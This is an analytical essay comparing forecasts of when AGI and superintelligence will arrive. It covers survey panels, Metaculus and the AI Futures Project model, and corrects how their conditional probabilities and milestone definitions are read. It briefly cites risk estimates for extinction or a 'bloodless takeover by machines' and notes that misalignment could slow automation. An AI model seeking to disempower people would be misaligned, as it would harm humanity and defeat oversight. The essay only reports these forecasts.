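The latest dates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists, according to its introductory white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Superforecasters answer the same questions. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk gave their dates ahead of a small meeting called the Summit on Existential Security. Metaculus users can answer separate questions on "weakly general" and "general" AI at any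 time. The earliest date comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine new forecasts, one of which reads, in full, "AGI 2027."

| Forecasters | What counts as AGI | Condition | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report | No definition | None | 2027 (no probability given) |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 people | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes four tests | None | September 2027 |
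| Metaculus, about 1,900 people | "General" AI: one system passes four harder tests | None | November 2030 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | AI can do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply than people | None | 2033 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Commercial AI outdoes 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, and most of the panel agrees that it does | This happens before 2100 | 2047 |
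| LEAP experts | The same | The same | 2050 |

The AI Impacts survey of 2023, with its two dates of 2047 and 2116, would stretch the range further.

### Removing the condition from the panel's date

The panel answered its AGI question in two parts in April and May 2026. Respondents first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert's answer to the first part was 80 percent. The median expert's answer to the second was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

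The institute's heading for these results ends "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", but that forecast is conditional. The condition has an 80 percent chance of being met, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 40 percent, not the 50 percent that the heading suggests on its own. The other conditional probabilities also need to be multiplied by 0.8 to get the overall chances.

| Year | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
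|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5 percent. The conditional chance is 50 percent in 2050 and 75 percent in 2065, so if it rises steadily between those years, it reaches 62.5 percent in about 2057.

The same method works for any forecast of this kind. If q is the chance that the event happens before the cut-off, the overall chance reaches p when the conditional chance reaches p/q. The correction is small when q is close to 1 and grows quickly as q falls. With the panel's conditional dates, the overall chance would reach 50 percent in about 2052 if q is 95 percent, in about 2077 if q is 60 percent, and not this century if q is below 50 percent.

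The superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a conditional median of 2047. If their dates are spread out like the experts', their overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2054. Their answers imply a 40 percent chance by 2047, whereas Good Judgment's superforecasters, in May 2023, gave AGI a 40 percent chance by 2070. Three years of rapid progress in AI explain some of that 23-year difference, but the definitions must explain some of it too, because Good Judgment's AGI also had to be able to do physical jobs.

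The 2057 date is approximate. If AGI is more likely to arrive in the early 2050s than in the early 2060s, the true date is a year or two earlier than the straight-line estimate. Combining two medians creates a larger uncertainty, because the person with the median probability may not be the person with the median date.

Suppose three experts spread their dates around their own medians as the panel did. One gives AGI a 95 percent chance before 2100 and a conditional median of 2060. Another gives 80 percent and 2040, and the third gives 60 percent and 2050. The medians of their answers are 80 percent and 2050, the same as the panel's, so the calculation again gives 2057. But the dates by which the experts each give AGI a 50 percent chance are about 2062, 2047 and 2077, and the median of those is 2062. Other combinations would give a date earlier than 2057. Anyone with the individual answers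 could avoid this problem by calculating each person's date first and then taking the median.

### What the panel's date is a date of

Even after this correction, the panel's date is a forecast of when most of the panel will agree that a commercially available AGI exists, which is not quite the same as when AGI will exist. For example, OpenAI's internal model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof would not have counted, however capable it was, because nobody could buy access to it.

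Agreement could take longer still. Brockman and Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others disagreed about the same model, and there is no reason to expect a panel of several hundred to agree at once. If the panel took three years to agree, an AGI that went on sale in 2054 would be dated 2057. The panel could also agree too early, if a system impressed its members and later turned out to have serious gaps. A delay seems more likely, because showing that a system meets such a demanding definition would take a lot of testing.

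The institute's post describes the definition in two ways. In the main text, an AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In a footnote, an AGI must outperform "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost.

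On the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, the main text describes roughly an Expert AGI, while the footnote describes something between an Exceptional AGI and a superintelligence. The institute doesn't say in the post which wording the respondents saw. The main text is the better guide, because the institute presents the 80 percent as a forecast "according to this definition", and because the panel will need thresholds like those in the main text when it eventually judges the question. The footnote may be only a loose summary. But if respondents saw the footnote's wording, 2050 is too late a date for the main text's target.

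### A share of panelists reported as a probability

In the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, the institute gave respondents three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute reported that November that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance, which is the panel's best-known number.

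The institute had asked respondents "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for progress by then, not how likely each scenario was. Yarrow Bouchard pointed this out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, using an analogy from elections. A candidate who is forecast to win 55 percent of the vote might have a 90 percent chance of winning.

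Two experts with very different beliefs can both answer 23 percent. Suppose one thinks rapid progress is only 10 percent likely, and expects 80 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 17 percent if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.17, or about 23 percent. The other thinks rapid progress is 40 percent likely but expects a stricter panel, with 50 percent choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5 percent if it doesn't. That expected share is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, which is also 23 percent.

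The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found a further confusion. A footnote in the report described the question as asking for the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. That differs from both the share who will choose it and the chance that it will happen. If the report's writers mixed up these questions, respondents probably did too, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to this. The 23 percent is therefore a mixture of answers to different questions, and no formula can convert it into the probability of rapid progress.

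By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. Its researchers defended the question itself. They argued that people will still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can check the forecasts and reward accurate ones. That is a good reason to ask about votes, and titotal accepts it but suggests also asking respondents directly how likely they think each scenario is. Readers could then separate what experts expect of AI from what they expect of the panel.

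The entailment check could have revealed the problem from the numbers alone. The institute describes the rapid scenario as AI that can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. That is more than its definition of AGI requires, so rapid progress by 2030 should be less likely than AGI by 2030. Yet the panel later gave AGI only a 20 percent chance by 2039, which is inconsistent with a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. The check isn't strict, because respondents were choosing the closest of three descriptions, and the world might resemble the rapid one without matching every detail. But the conflict is large enough to justify rechecking the questionnaire.

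The words "slow" and "rapid" can mislead too. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Bouchard objected that this was far too much progress for the lowest option and might have raised people's expectations. One of the institute's report authors replied that the wording "best matching" covers anything slower, and that some respondents had instead complained that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

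Another of the panel's results shows that its date for AGI, whether 2050 or 2057, is probably too late to use as its date for transformative AI. The institute asked how AI will rank by 2040 on a scale of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is for technologies of the century, such as electricity, level 9 for technologies of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 for events like the rise of humans. In the spring of 2026, experts on average gave 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. The institute reports these figures as probabilities, so together they give a 35 percent chance of an effect at least as large as that of agriculture. The panel's answers about AGI imply only about a 22 percent chance that it arrives by 2040. The two results are compatible, since AI could transform society before it can do nearly all office work, and averages often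 differ from medians.

### Metaculus's tests

For its forecasts, Metaculus defines a weakly general AI as a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, correctly answer at least 90 percent of a set of questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to explore the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play.

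The tests for general AI are harder. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges can use images and sound. It must build a complicated model car from instructions when connected to a suitable robot. It must also average 90 percent on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75 percent in every subject, and solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems like those companies use in job interviews.

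Both targets are much easier than the panel's. A system could pass all eight tests and still be a poor accountant, because no test requires it to do a job. Some of the tests also bear little resemblance to work an employer would pay for. The dates of September 2027 and November 2030 are early partly because the targets are easier.

None of these questions had resolved by the second half of 2026, although AI systems had long been good at school mathematics. Each question resolves only when somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" the system, so building a capable one isn't enough. Somebody has to put a single system through all four tests, and laboratories have little commercial reason to run a Turing test or have a system play an old video game. The forecast for weakly general AI therefore depends partly on when somebody will run the tests.

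Metaculus forecasts also go out of date quickly. In October 2025, forecasters expected general AI in June 2033, and their date had hardly changed by February 2026, but in the second half of 2026 it was November 2030. The median for weakly general AI was June 2028 in June 2026 and then moved to September 2027. A writer who compared forecasts in February 2026 would have found that Metaculus users and AI safety leaders both gave 2033. These forecasts don't confirm each other, because Metaculus users were forecasting when AI would pass four tests and the safety leaders were forecasting when it would automate almost every job. If both groups were right, AI would have to go from passing the tests to doing nearly all human work in about a year.

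The forecast for the third question, about the wait between weakly general AI and superintelligence, can be used to estimate how likely the second is to follow the first within a given time. The median is 28 months, and the range displayed around it covers the middle half of the forecast. The forecasters therefore give superintelligence a 25 percent chance of following within about eight months and a 75 percent chance within almost ten years. Interpolating between the median and the upper figure gives a chance of roughly 60 percent within five years.

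Multiplying this number by the chance that weakly general AI arrives early enough gives a minimum chance of superintelligence by a given date. The forecast for weakly general AI reaches 75 percent in November 2029. If the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence doesn't depend on when weakly general AI arrives, the chance of superintelligence by November 2034 is at least 0.75 × 0.60, or 45 percent. The chance is somewhat higher than 45 percent because a system that arrived before November 2029 would leave more than five years, and one that arrived later could still lead to superintelligence by November 2034.

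The 28-month estimate starts from weakly general AI, so it doesn't apply to dates from other forecasts. Adding it to the panel's 2057 would put superintelligence at about 2060, but that date would have no clear meaning. A system that outdoes 90 percent of professionals at nearly all office work is much closer to superintelligence than one that passes the four tests, which is a reason to expect a shorter wait. But someone who doesn't expect AGI until 2057 thinks progress is slower than most Metaculus forecasters do, which is a reason to expect a longer one.

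### Grading "AGI 2027"

Benaich's review has made forecasts every year since 2018 and graded them the year after. Of the 69 graded so far, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. This record is unusually open, and most of the forecasts for the coming year are specific enough to grade. For example, one forecast is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for a customer, without an upgrade to the underlying model.

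Benaich's review forecasts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), contrasts this with forecasts that state their criteria first. By Huang's definition, the forecast would already be correct. By the definition in the main text of the panel's post, it would probably be wrong even if an extraordinary system appeared in 2027, because the panel would still have to agree. The review also gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether it means that AGI is almost certain or only more likely than not.

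The review has had this problem before. In 2018 it predicted that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion" without major alternatives appearing. A year later it graded this as partly right, commenting that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Lee reports that the review grades forecasts with several conditions on all of them instead of the easiest one, but this rule doesn't help when a forecast has no conditions.

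Another forecast on the same list would be more useful to someone worried about an intelligence explosion. It predicts that an autonomous AI team will set its own research agenda and, given equal time and computing power, outperform human-led research on AI models. People might still argue about what makes a comparison fair, but they would be arguing about the same event. Toner recommends using milestones of this kind in place of "AGI".

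### The people behind the dates

The AI safety leaders and the panel's experts were both asked about AI that can do people's jobs. The safety leaders named 2033 as the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of AGI. That date is unconditional, so it should be compared with the panel's unconditional date of 2057, which is about 24 years later. The published dates are only 17 years apart because the panel's, 2050, is conditional.

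The definitions don't explain much of the gap either. The safety leaders' definition requires AGI to be able to do more than 90 percent of 2025 jobs completely, including physical ones, at a lower cost than people. The panel's definition doesn't require physical work and allows AGI to cost five times as much as a person. The safety leaders' target is harder in those respects, and several of them said that including physical jobs made their dates later. One would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only work on computers.

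The panel's target is harder in other respects. It includes every non-physical occupation, sets the standard at the 90th percentile and requires both a commercial product and a majority vote. The safety leaders were told to consider only whether machines could do the work, not whether companies would adopt them. These differences might account for several years of the gap. Sarma and colleagues report that the way a question is framed can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. But it would take an unlikely combination of all these effects to produce a 24-year gap without any real disagreement about AI.

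Selection explains part of the disagreement. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to make AI safety their career, and those who expect it late in the century seldom become leaders in the field. The summit's organisers also chose whom to invite. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. Such close agreement is expected among people who read the same work and talk to each other, so the answers should not count as 59 independent opinions, though they are good evidence of what this group believes. The panel is broader, but it includes only people who agreed to answer monthly questions about AI.

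The panel's record suggests that its dates are too late. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a survey from late 2025, says that AI's benchmark results had outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. The same thing happened in spring 2026 while people were still answering that season's survey. The organisation METR measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. When the survey opened, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

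The same experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. Even the superforecasters' date looks late, because the record of 3 hours and 6 minutes was less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours and had just doubled between two updates of the benchmark.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd argued in a March 2025 article that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and now thinks progress has been faster than even that article predicted.

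This is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier. Forecasters who underestimate progress on benchmarks may still be right that the last few percent of office work will take a long time to automate, or that customers and regulators will delay commercial systems. The panel's forecasts have moved in the same direction. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both the first and the eighth surveys, nine months apart, the average expected level on Silver's scale rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

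### Joining a date to a risk

The safety leaders also estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. The safety leaders expect AGI in 2033, but a journalist could combine their median risk estimate with the panel's later date and write that experts expect AGI by 2050 and see a 25 percent risk that humanity will die out or lose control.

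It is also a mistake to multiply the panel's 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 by the safety leaders' 25 percent to get 20 percent. The 25 percent isn't conditional on AGI, so it already accounts for whatever chance the safety leaders see that AGI never arrives.

The double counting barely changes the result here, because the safety leaders have little doubt that AGI will come. If they give it a 95 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and think that all of the risk comes from it, their estimate of the risk given AGI is about 26 percent. Multiplying that by the panel's 80 percent gives 21 percent instead of 20.

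The difference in dates matters more. The safety leaders were judging a world in which AGI arrives in the early 2030s, while the panel thought people would probably have decades longer to prepare. Safety leaders who gave earlier dates tended to see more risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). Suppose the risk is 26 percent if AGI arrives before 2040 and 13 percent if it arrives later. The panel's answers imply about a 22 percent chance that it arrives before 2040 and a 58 percent chance that it arrives later. The total risk is then 0.22 × 0.26 + 0.58 × 0.13, or about 13 percent, and the simple product of 20 percent would overstate it by about half.

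The question put to the safety leaders also didn't mention AI. One respondent thought most of the danger came from indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also differed on what disempowerment meant. Some would not count a future in which machines were in charge but human values still shaped what happened. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

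The panel's date is better paired with the panel's own estimate of the risk, which it gave a few weeks later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. A catastrophe means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Both figures, the date and the risk, now come from the same panel, and the risk question is specifically about catastrophes caused by AI. Specifying the cause matters because the panel put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15 percent in the rapid scenario.

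To get one overall figure, a reader would need the probability of each scenario. The first survey's 23 percent for rapid progress is a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Without the probabilities, a reader can conclude only that the overall risk lies between 2 and 10 percent, assuming that moderate progress carries a risk somewhere between the other two. This is well below the safety leaders' 25 percent, but the two figures cover different outcomes. The panel would count a disaster that killed a fifth of humanity and left the rest in control, but not a bloodless takeover by machines, and the safety leaders would do the opposite.

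## The AI Futures Project's chain from automated coding to superintelligence

Most of these forecasters date a single milestone, but the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong, dates several and estimates how long AI will take to get from each one to the next. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which a company, OpenBrain, automates its programming, then its research, and soon afterwards builds a superintelligence. In December 2025 the group replaced the forecasting model behind the scenario, and published three updates during 2026.

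The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term AGI, much as Toner recommends. It forecasts more precise milestones and uses "AGI" only as a loose label for all of them, according to a footnote in *AI Futures Model* (2025), the post that introduced its new model.

### The milestones and how they changed

| Milestone | Version | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | April 2025 | As productive as an AI company's coders if all were "as competent as their best", 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous |
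| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | April 2025 | The same, for the company's best researchers |
| Automated coder (AC) | December 2025 | Can "fully automate an AGI project's coding work, replacing the project's entire coding staff" |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | December 2025 | Can "fully automate AI R&D, making all human researchers obsolete" |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | December 2025 | Exceeds the company's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher |
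| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | December 2025 | "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | December 2025 | "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks" |

Both versions end in superintelligence, but their early milestones differ, and AC is easier to reach than SC. An AC only has to match the company's present coders working without AI, while an SC does the work of a staff 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. With Lifland's settings, the new model gave late 2030 for AC and December 2031 for SC, so switching from SC to AC makes the forecast roughly a year earlier even if nobody's views about AI have changed.

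The term SAR stayed the same, but its definition no longer includes either factor of 30. An SAR now has to match a team made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. Forecasts of SAR made before December 2025 therefore refer to a much more powerful system than later forecasts do.

The short definition of AC is also stricter than the full one. The full definition requires only that an AC working alone be as productive as the human coders would be without AI. A company that had one might still keep all its programmers, because people and AI together could be more productive than either alone. A forecast of when AC will arrive is therefore not a forecast of when programmers will lose their jobs.

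TED-AI is fully defined as a system that could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. In November 2026 the group described it more simply as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a slightly higher standard. The SIAR threshold is the hardest to test. If a company's top researcher is two standard deviations above its median researcher, a SIAR is six above, a level about one person in a billion would reach.

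### From task lengths to an automated coder

The forecast of the first milestone started from METR's *time horizon*, which measures the length of tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a person. The simplest method extends the trend until it reaches the horizon that an automated coder (AC) would need. In April 2026 Kokotajlo assumed that the horizon doubled every four months and that an AC must succeed at 80 percent of tasks that take a person one year. The longest horizon METR had measured at that success rate was then 1.5 hours. A working year has 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to double log<sub>2</sub>(2,000/1.5), or about 10.4, times. That takes about 42 months, which puts AC in autumn 2029.

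The group's model adjusts this line for several factors. Growth in computing power, staff and data may slow down, which would delay AC. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring AC forward. The doublings may also get faster on their own. The group argues that AI will eventually beat people at coding tasks of any length, so the horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which can't happen if every doubling takes equally long. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10 percent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take 40 months in total. The 10.4 doublings in the example would take 27 months, moving AC from autumn 2029 to mid-2028.

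The date depends heavily on this choice. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings put AC in 2029 with accelerating growth and in 2034 with steady growth.

The date also depends on which horizon corresponds to an automated coder. In December, Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. The second is 1,200 times the first, or about ten doublings, which would take nearly three and a half years at four months each. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he lowered the required horizon from three years to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At the same doubling rate, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

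By August the group considered this a serious weakness, since it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other starting points in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. One is the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess above 1. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 at AC. On these estimates, the excess must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and AC arrives in May 2028.

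The main uncertainty is the present uplift. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported about 4 in an internal survey. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

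All three methods gave similar dates for AC, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the methods are not fully independent. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have chosen settings that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his own settings.

### From an automated coder to superintelligence

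After AC, the forecast depends on *research taste* rather than time horizons. Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. How soon an SAR follows depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves. The speedup from automated coding is limited because the company has limited computing power for experiments.

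What happens after SAR depends on whether AI's improving taste, which gets more from each experiment, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Let *b* be the time each doubling of research speed takes, divided by the time the previous doubling took. In the 2025 model *b* was about 0.7. If the first doubling takes six months, the next takes 4.2 and the one after that 2.9, and the whole infinite series takes 20 months. Lifland's median in the new model was 1.2, so the doublings take 6, 7.2 and 8.6 months, and taste alone produces no explosion. But *b* was below 1 in 38 percent of his simulations and below 0.7 in 17 percent. In simulations where *b* was at least 1, superintelligence can still arrive with the help of more computing power.

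In these simulations, with Lifland's settings, ASI had a 26 percent chance of following AC within one year and a 43 percent chance within three. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His median for AC was mid-2032, and treating that as his date for superintelligence assumes no wait between the two. If the wait doesn't depend on when AC arrives, the chance that AC arrives by mid-2032 and ASI follows within three years is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percent.

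Few published forecasts supply this premise, but the evidence for it is much thinner than the evidence for AC. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. It based its estimate of how fast research taste improves on how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. Kokotajlo trusted the model less on these later stages than on AC, and expected little new evidence about them within a year. But by August 2026, preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tests of research taste with verifiable answers, and Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast taste improves. The AI Futures Project also found that it had overlooked the time needed to retrain a model before a new algorithm can improve it. Correcting this lowered the estimated chance of very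 fast progress.

The weakest step is from SAR to TED-AI, because the two are defined by different abilities. An SAR chooses good machine-learning experiments, while a TED-AI also matches the best lawyers, economists and novelists. The group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability "very rough". Chalmers's argument needs a similar link between the ability that improves itself and the abilities that matter. An SAR could work on making AI better at law, which is a good reason to expect such a link here. But it might need data or feedback from lawyers that no amount of skill at AI research can replace, so reaching SAR doesn't entail reaching TED-AI by any particular date.

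### From benchmark tasks to programmers' jobs

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to score the result, but much of a programmer's work has neither. A forecast of when AC, the first step in the chain, will arrive may therefore predict only when AI can do tasks like METR's if it is based on task lengths.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) estimates that AI's time horizon, at a 50 percent success rate, is around 20 times longer on programming tasks that are cheap and easy to check than on METR's tasks. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. If the time horizon doubles every four months, extrapolating from METR's tasks would make a forecast for internal work up to about six months too early, and extrapolating from the easily checked tasks would make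 it nearly two years too early.

Six months is a small correction for a forecast this uncertain, and Redwood's author doesn't think the gap is growing rapidly. But a random sample of tasks is a lenient test of whether a company could do without its programmers, because the company would still need someone to do the rarest and hardest tasks and to notice when work has gone wrong. Halstead suggests that poor judgement or misalignment may become the bottleneck for AC, and coding uplift would then grow more slowly even if technical skill kept improving.

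The blog Second Thoughts raised a related objection to how the group checks its scenario against events. In early 2026 the group estimated that AI was progressing about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*. The blog pointed out that this figure was an average that mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17 percent of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that leading AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the prediction. In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90 percent, and explained that uplift lagged partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

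The reply about revenue is only partly convincing. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but a company can spend heavily on AI and still need every programmer it has. Uplift is closer to the definition of AC, so the blog was right to single it out, and the group's later preference for uplift over time horizons partly answers the objection. Measuring uplift is still a problem, since the METR study and Anthropic's survey give such different figures.

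### The dates in each update

| Published | Automated coder | Superhuman AI researcher | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2030 (both for SC) | – | Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland first half of 2032 | – | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | – | About 1.5 years earlier for both |
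| August 2026 | Halstead 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | – | All authors: likely in 2027 | 35–65% before 2028 |

Dates without a percentage are medians, and the ranges around them are wide. In December 2025 Lifland gave AC a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2085. An ASI could do an AC's work, so his 90 percent date for ASI could not be earlier than 2085. Kokotajlo gave a 6 percent chance that AGI would not exist by 2050.

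Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and see the same data, yet in January their medians for TED-AI were four years apart. In notes for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guesses that, apart from the model's settings, their biggest disagreement about when AC will arrive comes from intuition. Kokotajlo feels that progress in coding agents will lead to AC in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

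Until August, the group had not settled whether its dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown, such as government limits on AI, and some members assumed there would be none. Since then, all its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. For example, if SAR has a 60 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would delay it past then, the overall chance is 45 percent. Some of the apparent movement towards earlier dates could therefore come from the new assumption.

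### How newspapers reported the change

In January 2026, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. *The Independent*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several errors in the coverage.

Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027. That year was its *mode*, the single most likely year, and the medians were later. For example, someone might give AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 17 percent in 2028, 13 percent in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The mode is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 50 percent until the end of 2029. Newspapers compared the old mode with new medians. The same comparison would make this person's forecast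 appear to have moved back by more than two years, even if it hadn't changed.

The scenario made that confusion easy. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication that median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, says the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander and other team members had later medians, and he suggested reading the story as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

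Several newspapers also mistook the default dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's own. The defaults used Lifland's settings, which give later dates. This mistake is the most likely source of the claim that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2034. The December post does mention 2034, but only as the date another group's model gives for AGI and as Kokotajlo's date for AC if time horizons grow steadily, which he thinks is less likely.

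The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its account of past forecasts. On that definition, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. A move from 2027 to 2034 would be seven years, nearly three times the change in Kokotajlo's median.

The model's date for the superhuman coder changed the most, moving from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added about another. The group says these improvements to the model changed its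 views more than new evidence did, so readers who took the later dates as a sign that AI progress had stalled were mostly mistaken.

The group's own history of its AGI forecasts has a milder version of the same problem. It combines estimates that Kokotajlo and Lifland made for different targets. In November 2020, Kokotajlo estimated 2030 for the "point of no return", and in 2023 he estimated 2027 for AI that could automate 99 percent of fully remote jobs. In 2021, Lifland estimated 2060 for transformative AI. The post identifies these targets in its text, but a reader who looks only at the graph of "AGI medians" would think the forecasters had changed their minds in some places where the target had changed.

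### Superintelligence in 2027

In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these figures.

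Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from this that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Applying the 80 percent on a logarithmic scale gives the same figure, since 2<sup>0.8</sup> is about 1.7. The same method would turn METR's range of 1.3 to 3 into 1.2 to 2.4. With a speedup of 1.7, Anthropic was five months ahead of the fictional company in *AI 2027*.

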